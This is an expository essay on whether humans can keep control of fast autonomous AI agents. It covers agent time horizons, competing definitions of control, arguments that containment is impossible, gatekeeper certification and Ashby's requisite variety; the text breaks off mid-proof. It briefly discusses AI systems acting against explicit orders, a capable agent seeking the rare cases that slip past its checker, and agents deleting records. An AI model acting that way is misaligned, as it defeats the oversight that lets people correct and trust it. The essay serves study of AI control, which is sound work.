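# Whether and when humans can keep control of fast autonomous AI systems

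## What it means to control a system that acts faster than people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. People control an agent if they can set its goals, see what it does, and correct or stop it before it does serious harm. They have lost control once they can no longer correct or stop it in time. Acting in time is difficult because agents can act faster than the people responsible for them, and in greater numbers than those people can follow. Some researchers conclude on mathematical grounds that humans must lose control of advanced AI. Others think the outcome depends on how people build, supervise and govern the systems.

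Engineers describe control as a loop in which a controller senses the state of a system, decides what to do, acts, and senses again. A thermostat does this for an office that should stay within two degrees of 20°C. It reads the temperature, compares it with the range, switches the heating on or off, and takes another reading. Any of these steps can fail. A thermometer above a radiator reads warm while the desks are cold, and a small heater can't keep the room warm in a hard frost. A thermostat that took only one reading a day would also fail, even with an accurate thermometer and a powerful heater, because the temperature would leave the range between readings.

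An AI agent works in a loop. It reads the output of its last command, picks the next one and runs it. Its overseer, which may be a person, a team, a simple device or another AI system, checks and corrects the agent in a second, outer loop. The agent's loop can repeat many times for each pass of the outer loop, and whatever the agent does between passes goes uncorrected.

### How much work agents now do alone

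METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of this. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, they would grow roughly tenfold each year.

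Twenty-seven hours, or more than three working days, is the time a skilled person would need. The agent's own running time can be quite different. At a 50% horizon, the agent fails half its tasks and somebody has to find out which, so the horizon is not a length of time for which anyone can safely leave the agent alone.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is also more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the same held for the newest estimate of 27 hours, the true figure could be as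 low as 12 hours or as high as 62. The scarcity of long tasks in the data adds to the uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discussed a model that spring with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

A harder objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. In METR's own results, models also do worse when their work can't be checked automatically. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So people inside these companies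 probably still step in far more often than one would expect from the headline figure. It is unclear how long that will last, given the doubling time.

### Two definitions of control

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, sets a demanding standard. What he calls meaningful human control has five parts:

- comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing;
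- goal modification: they can change what it is working towards;
- behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it keeps to;
- decision override: they can overrule a particular choice;
- emergency shutdown.

Speed affects most of these forms of control. An override has no effect if it arrives after the money has left the account, and an explanation that takes a week to read is little use to somebody who has an hour.

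*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with what people want to get done. It defines being in control as being able to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. This definition excludes the sunrise, which comes whatever people do, and winning a fair lottery, which nobody can do reliably. Power over one thing, such as a field, is not enough, since a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry.

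They name four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them. There must be a working control loop. The means of control must have requisite variety, the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby's term for having enough different responses to cancel disturbances. And the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Their example is a delivery company. The company sets routes and schedules, the drivers steer, and the parcels arrive only if the drivers want to go roughly where the company wants them to go. Nobody at head office could react quickly enough to brake for a pedestrian, but they don't need to, because the driver does that.

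On this view, control comes in degrees, and a claim about control has to specify who holds it and at what level. The company can lose control of one van and still control its deliveries overall. A manager can control a project while the customers it affects have no control.

The same case can count as control under one definition and loss of control under the other. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The developers might have all five of Aguirre's powers over every model that produced the evidence, and the courts would still have lost control of their basic function, even if no AI system had gained control of anything. Conversely, Chin and colleagues hold that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. For a single fast agent, Aguirre's list is more useful because an engineer can test each item.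 It is much less useful for judging whether the agent's behaviour leads to a world people would choose.

### Control, alignment and what there is to lose

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what its developers and users intend. Aguirre objects that people often confuse it with control, and gives an example in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (2025), a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. When ChatGPT refuses to help a user mix a poison, it is aligned in that respect, because its developers wanted it to refuse, but it has not followed the user's instruction. A much more capable system that did what it calculated to be good for people, against their explicit orders, might be benign, but it would not be under control.

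An agent can also be misaligned but under control, as when its goal is badly specified but its operators watch every step and can halt it at will. Much ordinary software testing fits this description. Chin and colleagues define control differently, counting the fit between goals as part of it. This disagreement is partly about words. In practice, alignment and the power to intervene can substitute for each other up to a point. The less often anyone can check an agent, the more depends on what it does when nobody is checking.

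"Loss of control" has an equally wide range of meanings. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects several official and academic definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that ignored its operators for an afternoon, until someone cut its network access, could meet the European definition but would not meet the report's.

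The same review separates active loss of control, where an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. It also separates sudden loss from gradual loss, which builds up over years. Control can be lost passively and gradually without the AI system rebelling. Aguirre pictures a chief executive whose AI system keeps giving good advice until the executive's job has shrunk to approving it.

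Losing control of one system is different from humanity losing control of its future. Writers often assume that the first leads to the second, and Chin and colleagues rightly complain that it is not always clear how, concretely, this would happen. A runaway agent in a company's test environment is a serious incident, but a temporary one. Anyone who argues that such incidents would lead to a permanent loss of control for everybody has to explain why people could not recover, or why many such losses would add up.

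### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's best-known attempt to supply that explanation is an analogy to a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company. If the staff work without a break, as software can, they do ten 40-hour weeks of work in that time. If they kept human hours, they would do a little under two and a half weeks of work. Even when the executive is awake, ten minutes spent reading a memo is more than eight hours for the company, and a crisis that unfolds over a 40-hour working week is over in 48 minutes of the executive's time.

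If an overseer takes time *T* to notice something, decide and act, a system running *k* times as fast gets through *k* × *T* of its own time before any correction arrives. Aguirre's earlier version of the analogy set *k* at 100, so the company would get through 800 hours, or twenty working weeks, during the same eight-hour night. At fifty times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in about 32 minutes.

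In the story as Clark retells it in *Import AI 435*, his newsletter on AI research, the employees mean well, but they have work to do and cannot wait weeks for each signature. They find ways to bypass the executive and give decisions to people who can make them at the company's own speed, so the executive loses control even though nobody tried to take it.

The analogy is persuasive as a case against making one slow person approve a fast organisation's decisions, but it is weaker as a proof that no arrangement works. The delivery company's managers are far too slow to drive the vans, yet they keep control of deliveries because they set rules in advance and hire drivers who broadly share their aim. An executive who knew about the fiftyfold gap would presumably do something similar and install spending limits and alarms that operate at the company's speed. Aguirre would reply that in his case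 the workforce is also cleverer than the person writing the rules.

That reply is part of a larger case, in which Aguirre makes three arguments. The first is that control is adversarial by nature and sets people against a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that is faster and more strategic than they are, so they should expect to lose, whatever constraints they begin with. The second is that even if the system were perfectly aligned, control would still be impossible or meaningless, because people and the system differ so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought. The slow executive illustrates this second argument. The third is that developers are racing each other, businesses gain by delegating, and AI systems might spread on their own, all of which weakens whatever controls exist.

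These arguments depend on different conditions, so some could hold even if others fail. The adversarial argument applies only to a system whose goals conflict with its overseers' wishes. The argument from speed and complexity applies even without such a conflict, but only if the gap between the system and its overseers is very large, larger than the one between a manager and a good software agent today. The last argument depends on present incentives, which people can change, though doing so may be hard.

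Aguirre himself writes that a technical route to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory through formally verified systems, which come with a mathematical proof that they satisfy a stated requirement. Developers would have to build them with extreme care and expand their abilities gradually. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices.

### Theorem or engineering problem

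Two theses about the future of control follow from all this, and their supporters often talk past each other.

One argument is that loss of control follows from theorems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, and writes that the impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact". He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety and likens the problem to Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will halt. He reasons that nobody can meaningfully control what they can neither understand nor predict, and that anyone who could understand and predict a superintelligence would have to be superintelligent. He explains in a footnote that he wrote "approaches" because the formal results are less thorough and less vetted than those of pure mathematics, and because he hopes that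 some carefully constructed intelligence, built by quite different methods, could have provable safety properties.

Control often doesn't require prediction, so a system's unpredictability doesn't by itself show that people can't control it. A thermostat cannot predict who will open a window, but it keeps the room at 20°C because it reacts quickly and the heater is strong enough. Control does require a fast enough feedback loop and responses that match the disturbances, and whether people could ever arrange this for a system much more capable than themselves is disputed.

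The rival thesis is that control depends on engineering and institutions. Joanna Bryson puts it in the title of her chapter, *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*, in a NATO series volume on human oversight of AI in defence. Barrett and colleagues take a similar view and use a method from safety-critical industries, in which an accident is a failure to keep a system within stated safety constraints. An analyst examines the controller, sensors, actuators, delays and controlled process, and asks how each could let the system violate those constraints. Each failure found this way is one a designer might be able to fix. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether their framework can be applied to AI as capable as humans, or more so, and that there can be no evidence on it yet.

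Chin and colleagues don't fit neatly into either camp. They list conditions under which people keep control, which resembles an engineering approach, but they also conclude that AI systems far below superintelligence can cause people to lose varying degrees of control, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. These conclusions weaken the view that control depends entirely on one future threshold, and they don't support the expectation that good design will happen by default.

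The theses conflict less than their slogans do. A theorem about every possible program, or about any overseer, can be true even if engineers keep a particular agent within bounds for years. But a good record with today's agents would not show that the same methods work on a system that outthinks its designers. The remaining question is which systems the theorems cover, starting with the theorems about checking a program before anyone runs it.

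## What computability theory proves about checking programs in advance

If people could tell from a program's code that it would never do harm, its speed would matter much less, because they would have exercised control before it started. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can and cannot do, shows that such checking has limits. The best-known limit concerns whether a program ever stops, which looks like a simpler question than whether it ever does harm.

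### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that adds up a list of numbers halts when it reaches the end of the list. A program that keeps adding 1 to a counter, with no instruction to exit, runs forever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no such algorithm exists.

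The proof starts by assuming that such an algorithm, D, exists. Somebody could then write a program, G, that takes the code of any program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own code as input. G loops for ever if D's answer is "halts" and stops if D's answer is "runs for ever". When G runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G. This contradiction shows that an algorithm that is always right can't exist.

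If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it and waiting. But if it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never, and no general method can determine which.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from halting to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Never prints a password" is an example. Rice's theorem does not cover "is less than 100 lines long", because that concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting lines. Safety depends on what a program does, so the theorem applies to it.

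### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence. Its central proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is an algorithm, Harm, that takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether running them would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world. If that run ever finishes, HaltHarm calls a routine that harms people.
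3. The sealed-off run can't hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts on I, and does none if T runs for ever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Nothing can do that, so Harm doesn't exist.

The proof is valid and requires no assumptions about AI. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input includes the state of the world, and that it has at least one operation that harms people. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would need the algorithm that the proof shows is impossible, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

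This conclusion depends largely on the definition of a containment strategy, which must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A strategy that blocked every run would prevent all the harm and still not meet the definition. An overseer willing to refuse some harmless programs doesn't need Harm, and the theorem doesn't rule out that option.

The assumption about simulation also needs care, because a machine that can run a harmful program may never do so. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, including one that wipes its disk, but whether it does depends on what people install and which permissions they grant. No algorithm can sort all possible inputs into safe and unsafe for a machine that will run whatever its input describes, including harmful operations. The sorting becomes trivial if the designers have removed the harmful operation, because no input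 can then trigger it.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they think a superintelligence restricted in this way would be no use against epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but that is a forecast about which systems will be useful, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### No algorithm for all programs, no proof for this one

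*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a short program that nobody can currently certify as safe. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and looks for two primes that add up to each one, as 3 and 5 add up to 8. If it finds an even number with no such pair, it opens a safe, which stands for any forbidden action. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 has such a pair. The program never opens the safe if the conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

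The code is a few lines long, and nothing in it is hidden. It is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true and unsafe if the conjecture is false. The conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Pérez-Acle ran a version of the program for up to a million steps, enough to check every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. As a check, he ran a similar program built on the false claim that every square is below one million, and the test caught the violation at step 1,001. Testing can expose a violation within the range it covers, but it gives no information about what happens outside that range.

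This program's safety is hard to judge but not undecidable, because only questions about infinitely many programs can be undecidable. For a single program, either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the correct answer, but for this program nobody knows which. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that the program is safe, and Turing's theorem would still hold. A cautious gatekeeper could also reject the program or delete the line that opens the safe without waiting for a proof.

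The same gap appears in a puzzle that Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard containment would be. A "busy beaver" is the halting program of a given size that writes the most symbols. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In 2016, experts believed that about 40 remaining programs with five internal states would run for ever, but had not proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

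For any sound method of certifying safety, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that the method cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that method and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the method would have certified an unsafe program. Since the method is sound, no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without opening the safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, and each was under 1,000 characters longer than the corresponding certifier.

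Yet for anyone who accepts that the method is sound, the reasoning in the last paragraph proves that the program is safe. A stronger method could therefore certify that program, though it would fail to certify some other safe program. Every method has such failures, but they need not include a program that somebody wants to deploy.

### Does control require prediction?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

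- Under explicit control, it brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

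Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a version of the liar paradox to argue that explicit control of an AI system can never be complete. Suppose someone gives the system the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. Either way, there is an order that it does not carry out.

This shows very little about control. A car that can't comply with "Disobey!" still has working brakes, and its passenger can still choose the destination and tell it to stop. The passenger lacks only the power to have a self-contradictory order carried out, which nobody has ever had. Yampolskiy concedes much of this in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he wrote with Mario Brcic. The survey describes the proof as holding "under degenerate conditions" and points out that the same proof would show that nobody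 can control another person, or even themselves.

Yampolskiy's objection to delegated control is more serious. Like Aguirre, he argues that a system that decides what is good for people is not under their control. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that give up some safety or some control, but he accepts that a system that balances the two suitably could be very beneficial and carry limited risk. He also holds that anything short of 100% safety is insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. An impossibility proof cannot settle that claim, because it is a judgement about how much risk to accept.

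Yampolskiy's other well-known proof, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), is that nobody can accurately predict every decision a superintelligence makes. A person who could do so could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The argument's weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as intelligent as the system. Somebody with a copy of a deterministic system's software, the same inputs and enough computing power could predict its decisions by running the copy, without becoming any more intelligent. The conclusion is probably still true for a person working without such help, but that leaves open whether someone who can't predict each move can still bound the outcome.

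Yampolskiy's own examples suggest that a program can be partly predictable even when its individual actions are not. The developers of the chess program Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero could not predict their program's next move, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it did. Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise accept that the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient. Some limits on a program's behavior don't depend on prediction. If the software that manages the board rejects illegal moves, no chess program can move a rook diagonally, however strong it is.

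But chess is less reassuring than it seems, because the outcome the developers could predict was that the machine would beat its opponent. Chess also has a short, complete list of legal moves, unlike the world. Yampolskiy cites the idea that an agent might win by using facts people don't know, through strategies they wouldn't recognise in advance as likely to work. This seems plausible in human psychology, since nobody can list all the ways to persuade a person. People can bound the outcome of moves they can't predict, but only if they have blocked the system's ways around the bound.

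### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can verify an arbitrary AI system, and conclude that developers should stop trying to. They propose starting from a finite set of models and operations that have been proved to have a property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it, so that every resulting system has it too. This method can produce infinitely many systems, but it excludes many safe ones.

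Their first example is a neural network. A single pass through one always halts because it is a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs. A tester could in principle try them all, but 300 bits already give more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering outputs at run time. A "judge" function checks each output, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. This guarantees that the filtered system satisfies the judge on every input, although it makes the system slower and sometimes less useful.

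This guarantee doesn't hold for agents, because an agent calls a model in a loop that may run forever even though each call halts. A judge that approves outputs one at a time also doesn't assess their combined effect. To deal with the loop, Melo and colleagues propose forcing the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also want few possible final states, perhaps 32, so that human specialists can examine each one.

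Forced halting makes the safety question answerable in principle, but the answer may still be that the system is unsafe. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. For example, a program can delete a company's records and halt within a second.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite, halting systems does not remove the difficulty. He agrees that an exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system. But a guarantee that covers finite systems of every size is still undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Even a single finite system can be too large to search. Chess has roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions, so perfect play is computable in principle but not in practice.

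He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never passes an unsafe system, a complete one passes every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. Melo and colleagues have already given up completeness, so this is a weaker rebuttal than it seems. They accept rejecting safe systems that were not built from proven parts. A developer also needs a certificate only for the machine in the data centre and whatever it may turn into, not for every possible machine.

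### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's other main theorem is about what a system may turn into. He represents self-modification as a fixed rule that takes a program and produces its successor. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged, provided that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, which applies because having the same safety status after the rewrite is a property of a program's behaviour.

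He infers from this that lasting certification is available only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but some programs that keep changing can also be proved safe for ever. Suppose "safe" means that a program always answers and never outputs the number 1,000, and each rewrite adds 1 to every output. The theorem applies to this rewrite rule, which makes some safe programs unsafe. For example, a program that always outputs 999 will output 1,000 after the next rewrite. But a program that starts by always outputting 1,001 will output 1,002 after one rewrite, then 1,003, and so on. Its behaviour changes at every rewrite, yet it provably stays safe for ever because it always answers and its output only increases.

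The theorem rules out a general method that works for all starting programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular system under one particular rule. Gumbau Mezquita partly acknowledges this, noting that designers can avoid the theorem's limit by restricting a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. He also writes that whether a deployed system ever goes wrong is an empirical question that no universal theorem can answer. Unrestricted self-modification would still make a very poor starting point for a proof, because nobody would know what rule they were reasoning about.

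His result about testing is more immediately useful. Suppose version 10 of a system behaves correctly on inputs 0 to 10 and wrongly on everything above, version 11 behaves correctly on inputs 0 to 11 and wrongly above that, and so on. A tester who starts with inputs 0 to 10 and adds the next input for each new version sees a perfect score every time, although every version fails on all but finitely many inputs. Although nobody would build such a system by accident, the example proves that a system can get perfect scores on a growing test suite while every version fails just outside the tests.

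### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle, of San Sebastián University in Chile, asks what checkable evidence can establish. In his setting, an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper must back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. He considers a prohibition, a confidentiality rule and a duty to respond.

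| Rule | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can certificates confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied only to the first *T* steps | Yes | Yes, but checking can take about *T* steps |

If a program breaks a prohibition, a finite record can show it, such as "the program opened the safe at step 4,012", and anyone can check that record by running the program that far. No finite record can show that the program complies, because a later step might still open the safe. To check confidentiality, the gatekeeper has to compare what the program publishes under two different secrets. Outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and an output that has fallen behind may catch up. For the duty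 to respond, a finite record can't show compliance, because there is always another request to come, and it can't show a breach, because an unanswered request may still be answered.

Certificates can confirm a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events can settle it. People who write rules can therefore aim for requirements that such a record can settle, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, rather than ones it cannot, such as "never acts improperly".

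A time limit removes the undecidability. If the rule covers only the first *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for *T* steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect, and see whether it breaks the rule. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code, then open the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and do nothing if it is "forbidden". If the checker finishes early, the program has enough time left to make the verdict wrong. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs built this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the full run was right every time, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time.

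In the worst case, an infallible check on a week of a fast agent's activity takes roughly a week of computing at the same speed, so checking in advance would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

To measure how often the worst case comes up, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and compared the results of short test runs with whether each program was actually safe. Only 1.6% were unsafe. With an 8-step test, the share of unsafe programs that passed rose with length, from none of the shortest to 30.2% of the longest. For the longest programs, that share fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

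For confidentiality, by contrast, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, no matter how long it ran. At the longer test lengths that Pérez-Acle examined, all the wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so the two outputs never matched when the test stopped.

He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". That is encouraging for ordinary software, although random strings of simple instructions are a poor model of the code that AI agents write. It is less encouraging when a capable agent wants to get something past its checker, because the agent would have a reason to look for the rare cases where the obstacle arises.

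### Admitting enough without admitting everything

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that it must admit, the obligatory set *O*, from the larger set *P* of all permitted programs. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list *A* that contains everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*:

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

If an algorithm can always decide whether a program is on the list, the gatekeeper always reaches a verdict, and it admits every obligatory program and no forbidden ones. It doesn't matter whether *A* includes the remaining permitted programs. In his simplest example, each obligatory program has two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. A gatekeeper can easily recognise these programs, even though no algorithm can recognise all safe programs.

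Some working systems already check programs in advance by rejecting any they cannot prove safe. The eBPF verifier does this for extensions to the Linux kernel, and it rejects some harmless ones as a result. Proof-carrying code requires whoever supplies a program to attach a proof of its safety, so the receiving system only has to check the proof. Both methods get around the containment theorem because they are allowed to reject harmless programs.

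How much a safe list limits an agent depends on how many useful programs it leaves out. Pérez-Acle measured this on complete collections of very small finite models, where exact answers are available. The crudest safe list, which admits a model only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, let in 71.9% of the permitted models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For the equivalent confidentiality list, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better lists are certainly possible, but a simple one seems to exclude a larger share of permitted programs as programs grow. An agent that may submit only programs from a short list will be less useful than one that can write anything, so its developers will feel pressure to lengthen the list.

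### Verified designs and the meaning of harm

Engineers have formally verified substantial programs. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, and formally verified compilers. Rice's theorem did not prevent these projects from succeeding, because their developers needed a proof about only one program and could write that program with the proof in mind. Nobody writes the billions of numbers inside a large neural network that way. For AI agents, the more promising candidates for verification are probably the ordinary software around the model, such as the sandbox, the permission system and the code that enforces spending limits.

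The main practical objection to verification has long been its expense. Someone who knows a specialised language has to turn each requirement into a formal specification, a statement precise enough for a computer to check, and few organisations can afford this. Language models have begun to do some of this work. Zhou and colleagues describe a system in which a language model breaks a user's instructions into small factual questions, answers those that need judgement, and writes, in a formal language, the rules that connect them. A solver, a program that does exact logical reasoning, then checks whether the agent followed the rules.

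In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and a hotel stay that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The solver finds that the agent kept to the budget but broke the rule about dates. Across three sets of tests, Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over asking a language model for a verdict. When agents received the solver's feedback and tried again, their accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds.

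These checks cover what an agent has already done, so they don't certify its code in advance. The reference answers also came from a majority vote of three leading AI models, which could share the same mistakes. The proof covers only the logic, so if the language model misreads the arrival date, the solver will derive a valid conclusion from a false premise. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk comes from specifications that don't match what people meant. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Anyone who relies on a proof also relies on the software that checked it, and on whatever was used to check that software.

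For AI, the specification is the hardest part. Alfonseca and colleagues use a ready-made routine called HarmHumans, Melo and colleagues assume a judge function that already captures what people want, and Pérez-Acle writes that his forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". In most real cases, whether an action is harmful depends on facts outside the program. The same email may help a chemistry student or a poisoner, and the same $900 transfer may pay a supplier or a fraudster. A developer can hope to prove that an agent never moves more than $1,000 a day and never pays an account outside an approved list. But proving that its payments never hurt anyone would require a formal model of what every recipient will do with the money.

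## How complex an overseer has to be

When nobody can prove in advance that an agent is safe, its overseer has to catch and correct problems while the agent runs. Different problems may need different corrections, so an overseer with only a few possible responses could lack the one it needs. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ross Ashby (1956) proved the law of requisite variety, which sets a minimum for how many responses a controller needs. Aguirre cites this law in arguing that people cannot control a superintelligence.

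### Ashby's table

Ashby treats regulation as a game. One player, who stands for the disturbances, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible, ideally the same one every time, just as a thermostat should give 20°C in any weather. A small table of the kind he uses might have six disturbances and three responses:

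| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | D | A | B |
| 3 | E | C | A |
| 4 | B | D | E |
| 5 | C | E | D |
| 6 | F | G | H |

No letter appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gives the same response gets six different outcomes from the six disturbances. It can get fewer by varying its response. Playing α against disturbance 1, β against 2 and γ against 3 gives A each time. But each column has only one A, so a fourth disturbance must lead to a different outcome. Since one outcome can cover at most three disturbances, six disturbances lead to at least two outcomes. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there are at least *r*/*c* outcomes.

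The regulator may not be able to reach this minimum. In this table it can't get below three outcomes, because disturbance 6 shares no outcome with any other row and the other five disturbances need at least two more outcomes. An overseer can likewise miss the minimum if it has enough responses but not the right ones.

### The law in bits

Ashby calls the number of possibilities "variety" and usually measures it as a logarithm. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Division then becomes subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses:

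*V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>

Suppose an agent can have 64 equally likely faults (6 bits) and its overseer has eight responses (3 bits). At least 6 − 3 = 3 bits of variety remain, so there are at least eight different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can produce it for at most one fault, so the overseer can handle at most eight faults and fails on the other 56. If the developers restrict the agent to eight possible faults, 3 − 3 = 0 bits remain, and an overseer with the right eight responses can produce the acceptable outcome every time.

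When some disturbances are more likely than others, entropy replaces the simple count. Entropy, written *H*, is the average uncertainty about which possibility occurs, also measured in bits. *H*(R|D) is the uncertainty remaining about the response once the disturbance is known. The proof has four steps.

1. The joint uncertainty about disturbance and response splits in two ways: *H*(D) + *H*(R|D) = *H*(R) + *H*(D|R).
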